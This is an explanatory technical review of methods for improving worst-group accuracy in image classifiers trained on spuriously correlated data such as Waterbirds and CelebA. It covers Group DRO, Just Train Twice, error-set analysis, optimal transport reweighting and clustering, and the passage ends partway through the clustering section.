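# Improving worst-group accuracy under spurious correlations without subgroup labels

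## Spurious attributes, groups and worst-group accuracy

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Ordinary training doesn't restrict it to the parts of the picture that a person would look at. For example, a neural network might be trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most photographs of gulls and ducks have water in them and most photographs of woodpeckers have trees, so the network can classify most of its training pictures correctly by telling water from forest. It will then misclassify a duck on a forest path as a landbird. Its accuracy over all pictures may stay high because such pictures are rare, so the failure is visible only when somebody measures accuracy on them separately.

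The background in this example is a *spurious attribute*, a property that correlates with the class in the training data but does not define it. The bird's body is a *core feature*, which does define the class. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2023) describes every image this way, as core features plus a list of attributes whose frequencies may change between training and use. A *group* is all the examples that share one class and one value of the spurious attribute, so two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are *minority groups*, which are rare in training and have the background typical of the other class.

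The classifiers discussed here have two parts. An *encoder* turns the image into a vector of features, and a *last layer*, which is a linear classifier, turns that vector into a score for each class. The usual way to fit both is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which picks the parameters θ with the smallest average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;=\;\min_\theta \ \sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta)$$

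On the right-hand side the same average is sorted by group, with n_g for the size of group g and L_g for its mean loss. Each group counts in proportion to its size, so a group with one percent of the images has one percent of the say. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) removes that weighting. It is the lowest of the accuracies on the separate groups of the test set:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

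With two classes, random guessing has a WGA of about 50%. A classifier with a lower WGA does worse than guessing on at least one group.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

Two datasets dominate the image experiments. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the first, Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs in CUB, a dataset of bird species with pixel-level outlines, and pasted them onto scenes from Places, a dataset of locations. They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds". The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each type is split evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large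 enough to measure.

CelebA contains about 200,000 real photos of some 10,000 people, and each photo has yes-or-no labels for 40 facial attributes, according to *A Jointly Learned Deep Architecture for Facial Attribute Analysis and Face Detection* (2017). Sagawa and colleagues turned it into a benchmark by using "blond hair" as the class and the dataset's binary "male" label as the spurious attribute. They kept the official split, so nobody chose the group proportions.

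| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| CelebA | Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| | Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% |
| | Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| | Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% |

(A reader who looks the counts up in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, will find the two bird types interchanged there. The group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

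A rule that looks only at the background, calling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird, is right for 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images in the Waterbirds training set, or 95.0%. It is wrong on all 240 images in the minority groups, so its WGA is zero. On the test set, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and water, the same rule is right for half the images. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average accuracy on Waterbirds, which brings the rule's average back to 95.0%. An average on this dataset therefore needs a note on how it was computed.

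In CelebA, an even cruder rule, always answering "not blond", is right for 138,503 of 162,770 training images (85.1%) and wrong for every blond person, man or woman. This rule uses no attribute, and its accuracy comes from *class imbalance*, which means that one class is much more common than the other.

Waterbirds and CelebA have different correlation structures, although they are often reported side by side as instances of one problem. In Waterbirds, both classes are strongly correlated with a background, with 95% of landbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. In CelebA, only the blond class is strongly correlated with gender. Women make up 94% of blond people and 52% of non-blond people. Predicting "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would therefore be right on only 55.1% of the training images, far less than always predicting "not blond".

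Bayes' theorem lets us quantify the difference between Waterbirds and CelebA. Yang and colleagues use it to factor the probability of a class given an image into three terms, one for the core features, one for the attribute and one for the class frequency. If we ignore the core features, the class frequencies in Waterbirds give odds of 3.3 to 1 for a landbird. A water background is 19 times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds, so it changes the odds to 5.7 to 1 for a waterbird. In CelebA, the class frequencies give odds of 5.7 to 1 against blond. A woman's face is only 1.8 times as common among blond people as among others, so the odds are still about 3 to 1 against blond. A man's face raises them to 48 to 1 against. Gender never changes which class is more likely in CelebA, but for blond men it adds to the bias that the class frequencies already create.

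The remedy should therefore differ too. In the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, resampling the training data to balance the classes raised WGA by 16.5 points on CelebA and by 0.9 on Waterbirds, which was less than the variation between runs. Measuring accuracy by class also exposes the "not blond" rule, since its accuracy on the blond class is zero. It would not expose the background rule on data with the training proportions, because that rule is 95% accurate on each class.

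Some papers call every group whose attribute conflicts with its class a minority group. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) therefore count non-blond women as a minority group in CelebA, although they are the largest of its four groups. Under the definition used here, only blond men are a minority group.

### Group DRO, the supervised reference point

If every training image carries a group label, there is a direct way to aim at the worst group. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) replaces the average loss by the largest of the group losses. Sagawa and colleagues write this as a contest between the model parameters θ and a set of group weights q that are non-negative and sum to one:

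$$\min_\theta \max_{g} L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal because the maximum over q puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Compared with ERM, the fixed shares n_g/n have given way to weights that move during training. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, each with equal probability, and draw a training example from it.
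2. Compute the loss ℓ of the current model on that example and multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Rescale all weights so that they sum to one.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by the weight q_g.

Suppose four groups start with weight 0.25 each, one has a steady loss of 2.0 and the others 0.1, and the step size is 0.01. After a hundred draws from each group, the high-loss group has a weight of about 0.69. If the model then improves on that group, the group's weight stops growing relative to the others. Fixed weights, such as the inverse of group size, do not adjust to the loss, and Sagawa and colleagues give a small non-convex example in which no choice of fixed weights leads to the best worst-case solution.

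Group DRO loses its advantage over ERM when a large network fits its training set perfectly, and this weakness matters for every method built on it. All group losses are then close to zero, the maximum is as small as the average, and there is no gap between groups left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA with standard settings. Both ERM and Group DRO classified the training images almost perfectly in every group, but they had memorized the rare group, and both had a WGA of 41.1% on the test set. The results differed only when they kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly, with a much stronger penalty on large weights or with very short training. Under the strong penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7% and ERM 37.8%. They also tried adding a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant to be tuned, because models overfit small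 groups more. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

In a further test on CelebA, the same researchers withheld the "male" label and instead gave the algorithm "wearing lipstick" and four attributes with no particular relevance to the problem, which made 64 groups. WGA on the original four groups was 78.9%, about eight points lower than with the true label but still twice that of ERM. This suggests that a proxy can provide much of the benefit of the true label, at least when a person picks one that closely matches it.

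Liu and colleagues treat Group DRO as an oracle, an upper limit on how well a method without training group labels can perform. This is a sensible reference point, but the limit is not proven, and it is mathematically possible for a method with fewer labels to do better on a given test set.

### Who has which labels

Group labels cost money because someone has to know what the spurious attribute is and then mark it on each image. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) sort the better-known methods by where they still require these labels. Their survey is more useful if we also separate methods that fit parameters on group-labelled validation images from methods that use those images only to choose among trained models.

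| Label access | What the group labels do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Enter the loss of every training image | Group DRO |
| In validation, for fitting | Supply a balanced set on which to fit part of the model | Deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer |
| In validation, for selection only | Rank candidate models and settings | Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to images that a first model got wrong |
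| Nowhere | Serve only to score the final model | GEORGE, which clusters the encoder's features |

Access to validation labels can help more than expected, because the validation set may contain more examples of a rare group than the training set. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, a quarter as many as the training set, but its backgrounds are balanced, so it should contain well over a hundred waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that in a typical application the validation set would be as skewed as the training set, which would make tuning on it noisier.

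Every method in the table trains with class labels, even when group labels are missing. Each bird is labeled as a waterbird or a landbird, and only the background is unlabeled. A *self-supervised encoder* learns from images alone, with neither class nor group labels, but it still needs class labels to fit a last layer that predicts the class. When group labels are missing altogether, a method designed for groups can use the classes as groups, as Yang and colleagues did in their benchmark. Group DRO then minimizes the loss of the worst class. Computing WGA requires group labels on the test set, regardless of how the method was trained.

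### Why simple features tend to come first

A network trained without group labels needs another signal of the spurious attribute, and the most widely used is the order in which networks learn. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) name two causes of reliance on spurious attributes. The statistical cause is that the groups are of very unequal size, and the geometric cause is that training favours features that are simple to extract, a tendency called *simplicity bias*.

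*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. The fewer pieces, the simpler the feature. For example, colour separates white swans from most bears with little more than a single threshold, but it fails on polar bears. Shape is a more complex feature because it needs a complicated boundary, though it almost never fails. In one experiment, each image stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. The networks used only the digit. Scrambling the digits across images reduced accuracy to chance, while scrambling the photographs had no effect. On synthetic data, networks favoured the simple feature even when it was less reliable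 than the complex ones.

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) showed that a spurious correlation does not by itself harm accuracy. They coloured handwritten digits so that each digit went with one colour in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images without the correlation, against 96.4% for a network whose training data lacked it. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the misleading attribute, accuracy was 99.97%. The same correlation hurt only when the attribute was easier to learn than the class. In that case, the loss on images that followed the correlation dropped to near zero first, while the loss on the exceptions rose before it fell.

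LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove how this happens in a two-layer network whose inputs are strings of d plus and minus ones. The class depends on whether the first two entries are equal, so neither entry is informative without the other. The third entry is the spurious attribute, which agrees with the class except in a fraction λ of cases. Because this entry is informative by itself, the weights on it receive a clear gradient signal from the first steps of training. The weights on the core feature also grow, but from a start that is smaller by a factor of about √d. Once the network classifies the majority examples with a wide margin, their loss is nearly flat and they contribute almost no gradient, so most of the data no longer helps the network learn the core feature. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and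 to zero on the minority, even with enough data to learn the core feature if the spurious one were absent.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. For constant λ, the same researchers have simulations and an idealized calculation in which the core feature catches up later, in different neurons, while the spurious feature persists. Waterbirds has a λ of 5%, and a result about a limit cannot determine which of these two regimes describes a real dataset. The learning order is more likely to carry over, with the spurious feature learned first and the core feature later or not at all.

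It is less certain that networks rely on spurious features because those features are simple. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which may happen to be simple in our data. Waterbirds cannot distinguish these explanations, since forest texture is both easier to detect than a bird's build and far more common than the build of any one species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition involving both simplicity and frequency. In a linearized model, the spurious feature leads early in training if it is frequent enough and sufficiently stronger than the core feature.

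The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has a fixed part, the length L of the rule, and a part that grows with the number of images N, namely the extra bits D per image that the rule's mistakes cost. The core rule is longer but makes fewer mistakes, so it wins once

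$$N > \frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{spurious}}}{D_{\text{spurious}}-D_{\text{core}}}$$

In Waterbirds the background rule errs on 240 of 4,795 images, which keeps the denominator small and the required N large. With more images in the same proportions, a learner would eventually switch from the background to the bird. Marty and colleagues found such switches in networks that classified coloured digits. They warn that with still more data, a network may move on to cues that are more complex than the core feature and as unreliable on other data as the original spurious cue.

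## Training errors as a sign of minority-group membership

If a network learns the background before it learns the bird, its early mistakes should fall on birds in unusual places. Finding those mistakes takes only class labels. Several methods therefore train a *reference model*, a first model whose only purpose is to reveal which examples follow the spurious attribute, and use its errors in place of group labels. The reasoning runs as follows:

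1. The reference model learns the spurious attribute before the core feature.
2. It therefore errs mainly on minority examples.
3. A model trained with more weight on those examples learns the core feature.

Whether the spurious attribute comes first depends on how strong it is and how often it agrees with the class. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, derived a condition for a two-layer convolutional network. Each image in their model is a handful of patches. One patch carries the core feature with strength β_c, another carries the spurious feature with strength β_s, and the rest are noise. The spurious feature agrees with the class in a fraction α of the training images. Let x_t measure how well a neuron has aligned with a feature after t training steps of size η. Early in training, and leaving out logarithmic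 factors,

$$x_{t+1}\approx x_t+\eta\,A\,x_t^2$$

where A is at least β_s³(2α−1) for the spurious feature and at most β_c³ for the core feature. Because the growth depends on the square of the current value, a small lead turns into a large one. If A is half as large for the core feature and both start equal, the core feature has only doubled by the time the spurious one takes off. The spurious feature therefore wins whenever

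$$\beta_c^3<(2\alpha-1)\,\beta_s^3$$

For the network to learn the background first, the background needs to be only about 4% stronger than the bird with α = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, but about 71% stronger with α = 0.6. If the core feature is stronger, the network learns it first, however unequal the groups are. Nobody can determine these strengths by looking at the images, so the condition explains when errors should be informative but can't be checked on a new dataset in advance.

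### Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice

Nam and colleagues turned the learning order that they had observed on coloured digits into a method, *Learning from Failure* (LfF), which trains two networks side by side. The first network is meant to become as biased as possible. Liu and colleagues, who compared LfF with a method of their own, write its loss as

$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-p_B^{\,q}}{q}$$

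where p_B is the probability that this network gives to the correct class and q is a setting between 0 and 1. This is the *generalized cross-entropy*. The ordinary cross-entropy is −log p_B, and differentiating both shows that the gradient of the generalized version is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p_B^q. With q = 0.5, an image with p_B = 0.9 keeps 95% of its gradient and an image with p_B = 0.01 keeps 10%. The network goes on learning from the images it already gets right and mostly ignores the others, so whatever it learned first becomes entrenched.

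The second network is the one that people would use. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has a weight that compares its difficulty for the two networks:

$$W=\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B+\log p_D}$$

Here p_D is the second network's probability for the correct class. If the biased network gives a waterbird on water a probability of 0.95 and the second network gives it 0.6, the weight is 0.09. For a waterbird on land, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.4, the weight is 0.77. The weights change at every step because both networks are still learning.

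*Just Train Twice* (JTT), the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces the two interacting networks with two ordinary training runs:

1. Train a reference model with ERM for T epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set, and stop early.
2. Collect the *error set* E, which contains every training image that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a new model from the start on data in which each image in E appears λ_up times and every other image once.

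The second run minimizes

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{i\in E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)\;+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

Stopping early is essential, because a network that has memorized its training set makes no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, WGA was high when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. The final settings were 60 epochs and a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, and one epoch and a factor of 50 on CelebA. JTT reached a WGA of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, compared with 78.0% and 77.2% for LfF and 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM in the same experiments. JTT and LfF were both tuned using group labels on the validation images, and they lose their advantage over ERM without those labels.

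The error set also has to stay fixed, at least for a while. When Liu and colleagues updated it every 10 epochs with the second model's errors, WGA on Waterbirds dropped to 77.1%, while updating it every 50 epochs gave 88.6%. This fits the reasoning above, because once the second model relies less on the background, its errors have other causes and no longer indicate minority-group membership. An older approach, which minimizes the average loss over whichever fraction of images currently has the highest loss, has the same weakness and reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. During training, between 1% and 10% of its high-loss images were waterbirds on land, compared with 19% of JTT's error set.

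### What the error set contains

Garg and colleagues give a formula for the share of minority examples among the errors. Let ρ be the fraction of training images on which the attribute fits the class, and let ε be the fraction on which the reference model departs from the attribute. If ε is the same in every group, the model errs on a fraction ε of the majority examples and 1−ε of the minority examples. Bayes' theorem then gives

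$$P(\text{minority}\mid\text{error})=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, the numerator is 0.049 and the denominator is 0.068. Minority examples then make up about 72% of the errors but only 5% of the data, a 14-fold enrichment. The value of ρ comes from the dataset, but Garg and colleagues assumed the value of ε, and the result depends heavily on it. The minority share of errors falls to exactly half at ε = 0.05 and to 32% at ε = 0.10.

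Liu and colleagues looked up the true groups of the images in JTT's error sets. They report *recall*, the fraction of a group that the error set contains, and *precision*, the fraction of the error set that belongs to the group.

| Group with the lowest ERM accuracy | Share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |

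The error sets therefore contain nearly all of the worst group, along with many other images. Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each of the other groups is, and from these figures one can work out roughly what the Waterbirds error set contained and how the factor of 100 changed the balance of the training data:

| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of weight before | Share of weight after |
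|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 68 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |

Minority examples make up about 46% of these errors, well below 72%. The largest group in the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. The reference model evidently relied on the background but was also biased towards "landbird", the more common class. It misclassified 13% of waterbirds on water but only 0.1% of landbirds on land, so ε differed greatly across groups.

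JTT's error set includes many majority-group examples, but it has the right mix of groups for upweighting to cancel most of the correlation between background and class. Before reweighting, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds appear against water. Afterwards, the weighted figures are 75% and 64%, so the background only weakly predicts the class.

Three further experiments by Liu and colleagues support this reading. When they swapped each image in the error set for a random one from the same group, WGA changed from 86.7% to 86%, so the particular images hardly mattered. When they removed the waterbirds on water from the set, WGA fell to 80.7%. When they used the true group labels to upweight exactly those images whose background conflicts with the class, WGA was only 75.9%. That set contains only minority-group images, but upweighting both minority groups by the same factor leaves landbirds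 much more common than waterbirds. JTT's error set also included majority-group images, which happened to correct this class imbalance.

On CelebA the errors are a much weaker sign of minority membership. Suppose a reference model misclassifies 55% of blond men, 10% of blond women and 2% of everyone else. These are assumed rates, though the first two are close to the ERM test errors that Liu and colleagues report (53% and 11%). Applied to the training counts, they give:

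| Group | Training images | Assumed error rate | Errors | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 55% | 763 | 13% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 10% | 2,288 | 39% |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 2% | 1,433 | 25% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 2% | 1,337 | 23% |

Blond men are over-represented 15-fold among the errors on CelebA, but seven of every eight errors still come from other groups. Even if the model misclassified every blond man, they would make up only 22% of the errors, because the other groups are so large that even a small error rate produces many mistakes. The formula of Garg and colleagues doesn't account for this because it assumes a model that predicts the attribute, and on CelebA such a model would be far less accurate than any trained network.

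JTT's error set on CelebA has about 14,000 images, and about three quarters of them are blond women. Upweighting these images by a factor of 50 changes the class odds from 5.7 to 1 against blond to about 2.6 to 1 in favour, but only lowers the weighted share of women among blond people from 94% to 89%. On this dataset, JTT mostly changes the class balance and does little to the link between blond hair and gender. Much of its gain may therefore have the same source as the gain from class balancing in the benchmark of Yang and colleagues.

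Errors are also a less reliable sign of minority-group membership when the spurious correlation is weaker. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) built versions of Waterbirds in which the background matches the class in 70% to 100% of the training images. They trained a network with ERM, split the held-out images of each class by whether the network classified them correctly, and retrained the last layer on equal numbers of correctly and incorrectly classified images. They chose these images either at random or by loss, taking the misclassified images with the highest loss and the correctly classified images with the lowest. The loss-based method assumes that these images are the most likely to belong to the minority and majority groups, respectively.

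| Share of images whose background fits the class | ERM | Random choice | Choice by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71.3% | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| 90% | 76.4% | 75.1% | 86.5% |
| 80% | 83.4% | 78.6% | 83.8% |
| 70% | 84.4% | 75.5% | 79.7% |

At a 95% correlation, whether an image was classified correctly was too coarse a signal, and using the size of the loss compensated for this. At 70%, both variants had a lower WGA than the network they started from. Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that errors under a weak correlation often have causes other than the background. A weaker correlation also raises ε, because the network learns more about the bird and its predictions depart from the background more often. Its errors are then a weaker sign of group membership. If ε stayed at 0.02, the enrichment formula would predict the opposite, with minority images making up 95% of the errors at ρ = 0.7.

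### Sorting errors into a tree

LfF and JTT use the errors during training and then discard them. Garg and colleagues build them into the classifier, which they call a *neural classification tree*. For Waterbirds it grows like this:

1. Train a network briefly, with one output for landbirds and one for waterbirds.
2. Split each class in two. Images that the network classified correctly go to the class's easy branch, and misclassified images go to its hard branch.
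3. Replace the two outputs by four, one for each branch, and train the network to assign every training image to its branch.
4. Repeat the split if a stopping rule, which needs no group labels, allows it.

Each new output builds on the features of its parent. The easy branches have a linear output, while the hard branches have a small additional network because their images need more than the parent had learned. An extra loss term preserves the parents' classifications during this training. Since a test image has no label to show whether the first network classified it correctly, all four outputs score it in parallel. The branch with the highest score gives the predicted class and indicates whether the image resembles the easy or the hard examples of that class.

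After one split, averaged over five runs, the branches captured the following shares of each group:

| Group | Branch of its own class | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | Hard | 82.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | Hard | 74.4% |
| Blond men | Hard | 73.3% |
| Landbirds on land | Easy | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | Easy | 89.5% |
| Blond women | Easy | 74.2% |

These are recall figures, and a hard branch can capture most of a minority group without consisting mostly of that group. At the training proportions of CelebA, 73.3% of blond men is about 1,000 people, and the 25.8% of blond women who miss their easy branch are about 5,900. Any of these women may land in the same hard branch as the blond men, so they could outnumber the men there.

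The tree reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, without group labels in training or validation. The first network had only 18.6% and 23.7% after its single epoch, so most of the accuracy came from the later training on the branches. Garg and colleagues had to retrain the whole network to get these results. When they froze the encoder and trained only the new outputs, worst-group accuracy was 42.3% on Waterbirds and 45.2% on CelebA.

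Their theoretical case for separate branches is weaker than these results. They consider images with one noisy measurement of the core feature and one of the spurious feature. When the spurious feature is strong, a pair of specialist classifiers, one for images whose attribute fits the class and one for the rest, misclassifies 1.3% of each kind. The best single linear classifier misclassifies 15.9%. But this comparison assumes that the images are already sorted into the two kinds. When the attribute is as likely to conflict with the class as to fit it, the spurious measurement carries no information about the class. No classifier given only the image can then have an average error below 15.9%, and its worst-group error is at least as high as its average. This limit also applies to a tree, so the tree's accuracy must have another explanation, such as the extra weight that the small hard branches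 receive in training.

The approach also helps little when the reference model makes few errors on the minority group. Garg and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, with very few eights in the training set. ERM already had a WGA of 93.9%, and the tree had 93.7%. The first network classified many of the eights correctly, so they went down the easy branch.

### Mislabelled images

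Training errors can come from wrong labels instead of minority-group membership. If someone labels a landbird in a forest "waterbird", a network that relies on the background will predict "landbird" and get it wrong, just as it would with a real waterbird in a forest. Because the majority groups are so large, these mislabelled examples can outnumber real minority examples. Flipping 10% of the labels in Waterbirds would create about 350 false waterbirds on land, while only about 50 real ones would keep their label. JTT would then repeat both a hundred times.

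Choosing by loss, which helped Ghaznavi and colleagues, can make this worse, since mislabelled images tend to have the highest losses of all. Nor is the problem confined to artificial noise. Ghaznavi and colleagues noticed wrong labels in CelebA, and Waterbirds contains some as well, according to Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. They compared the WGA of several methods on Waterbirds after flipping a fraction of the training labels at random:

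| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Optimal transport reweighting | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

The rows for JTT and END come from a 2022 paper by Oh and colleagues, so the conditions may differ somewhat, but JTT's accuracy drops too much for that to matter. Group DRO also loses much of its accuracy, even though it has group labels for every training image, because it too puts weight on whatever has a high loss. END, the method of Oh and colleagues, still relies on a first model but selects images that model is uncertain about. This makes it stable under label noise but reduces its WGA on clean labels.

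Jo and colleagues do without a reference model's errors altogether. Their method needs a reference set instead, made up of validation images with known groups. For Waterbirds it contains 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land. The method then asks which training images resemble this set, using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost:

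1. Turn every image into a feature vector with an encoder that has never been trained on the task.
2. Within each class, spread one unit of mass evenly over the training images and one unit evenly over the reference images.
3. Find the cheapest plan for moving the first onto the second, where the cost of moving mass between two images is the squared distance between their vectors.
4. For each training image i, compute f_i, the rate at which the total cost would rise if that image had more mass.
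5. Train once with ERM, giving image i a weight based on f_i.

The weight is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Afterwards the method rescales the weights so that each class has the same total, and caps the largest ones. A landbird with a false "waterbird" label is compared with real waterbirds on land. Its features lie far from theirs, so it receives a low weight. A typical waterbird on open water also receives a low weight, because its background is wrong for the reference set. On clean data, the average waterbird on land had 10.2 times the weight of an average training image, and the average landbird on land 0.3 times.

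Measuring only the distance to the nearest reference images gave a much lower WGA, 76.7% against 90.9%. Jo and colleagues attribute the difference to competition among training images. Any number of them can be close to the same reference image, but that image can receive only a fixed amount of mass, so similar training images raise each other's transport cost.

The method also coped with label noise confined to the minority groups. With 60% of the labels in those groups flipped, its WGA was 78.3% on Waterbirds, while a rival that corrects each label using similar images fell to 7.5%. However, the reference set for this experiment held only minority examples, whereas the one for noise in all groups held equal numbers of examples with and without the usual background. A user would therefore have to know or guess which kind of noise the data contain.

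This reply gives up the premise more than it defends it, because the groups of the reference images, rather than the training errors, now indicate which examples belong to a minority group. Sixty reference images were enough to reach 89.8%. Jo and colleagues also tried a version without group labels, which used the entire validation set as the reference and reached 89.3%. They tested this version only on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced by design, and they acknowledge that the balance probably helped.

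### Attributes that the network learns slowly

For training errors to mark minority examples, the network must not only learn the spurious attribute first but also go through a period of using almost nothing else. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces SpuCoSun, a dataset designed to test what happens when that period is less clear-cut. Its four classes are kinds of places: recreational, residential, cultural and infrastructure. The spurious attribute is an object that an image generator added to the scene. Recreational places usually come with sports equipment, residential ones with fruit or vegetables, cultural ones with baked goods and infrastructure with containers. The usual object appears in 98.5% of each class, and each of the other three kinds in 0.5%.

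Joshi and colleagues made two versions that differ only in the objects. In the fast version, each kind is always the same thing, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version it varies among three things, such as a basketball, a golf ball and a tennis ball, and a network takes longer to learn what they have in common. Even then it learns the objects before the places. The results, as WGA, were:

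| Method | Training group labels | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | No | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | No | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | No | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| Group balancing | Yes | 69.9% | 64.4% |

SPARE clusters a network's outputs early in training, EIIL searches for a division of the data on which a reference model is unreliable, and group balancing samples equally from all groups. JTT was within 1.2 points of Group DRO with the fast attribute but 9.7 points behind with the slow one. The slow attribute harmed ERM less, but its effect was harder to correct without group labels. Joshi and colleagues checked the inferred groups and found that the methods misidentified more minority examples as majority ones in the slow version. By the time the reference model has learned the objects, it has also learned something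 about the places, so it classifies some minority images correctly and leaves them out of the error set.

The slowly learned attribute did not hurt EIIL, although EIIL also starts from a reference model trained with ERM. JTT's weakness may therefore come as much from using only whether the model's predictions are right or wrong as from the model itself. The experiment also covers only a moderate case. If the network learned the attribute after the core feature, the condition of Deng and colleagues suggests that there would be less harm to repair.

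Joshi and colleagues also compared datasets with different numbers of groups. Averaged over all methods, WGA was at most 5 points below average accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups each. The gap was almost 10 points on two datasets with eight groups and 18 points on SpuCoSun, which has 16. Having more groups is a handicap for JTT because it upweights every image in its error set by the same factor, whichever minority group the image belongs to. JTT trailed Group DRO by 2.6 points on Waterbirds, 7.9 on CelebA, and 9.7 to 10.6 on the three datasets with more groups.

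But methods that use group labels also did worse. Group DRO fell from 85.7% on Waterbirds to 65.5% on SpuCoSun, where it gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size. These datasets also differ in their images, their classes and the strength of their correlations, and Joshi and colleagues point out that nobody can change the number of groups while holding everything else constant. Inferring the groups from errors therefore accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy.

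## Clusters of images as stand-ins for groups

Clustering groups the images in each class that lie near each other in feature space. Unlike a split based on training errors, it can produce more than two groups per class and can catch minority examples that the reference model classified correctly. The premise is that images with the same value of the spurious attribute, such as a forest or lake background, lie close together, because the background fills most of the picture and a network trained with ERM relies on it. The clusters should then roughly match the groups and can serve as pseudo-groups.

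A cluster is still not a group. Its images need not share the spurious attribute, because their vectors may lie close together for another reason, such as pose, lighting or the colour of the bird. Suppose a method splits a class into K clusters and gives each the same total weight. If π_k is the share of minority examples in cluster k, their share of the reweighted class is

$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k$$

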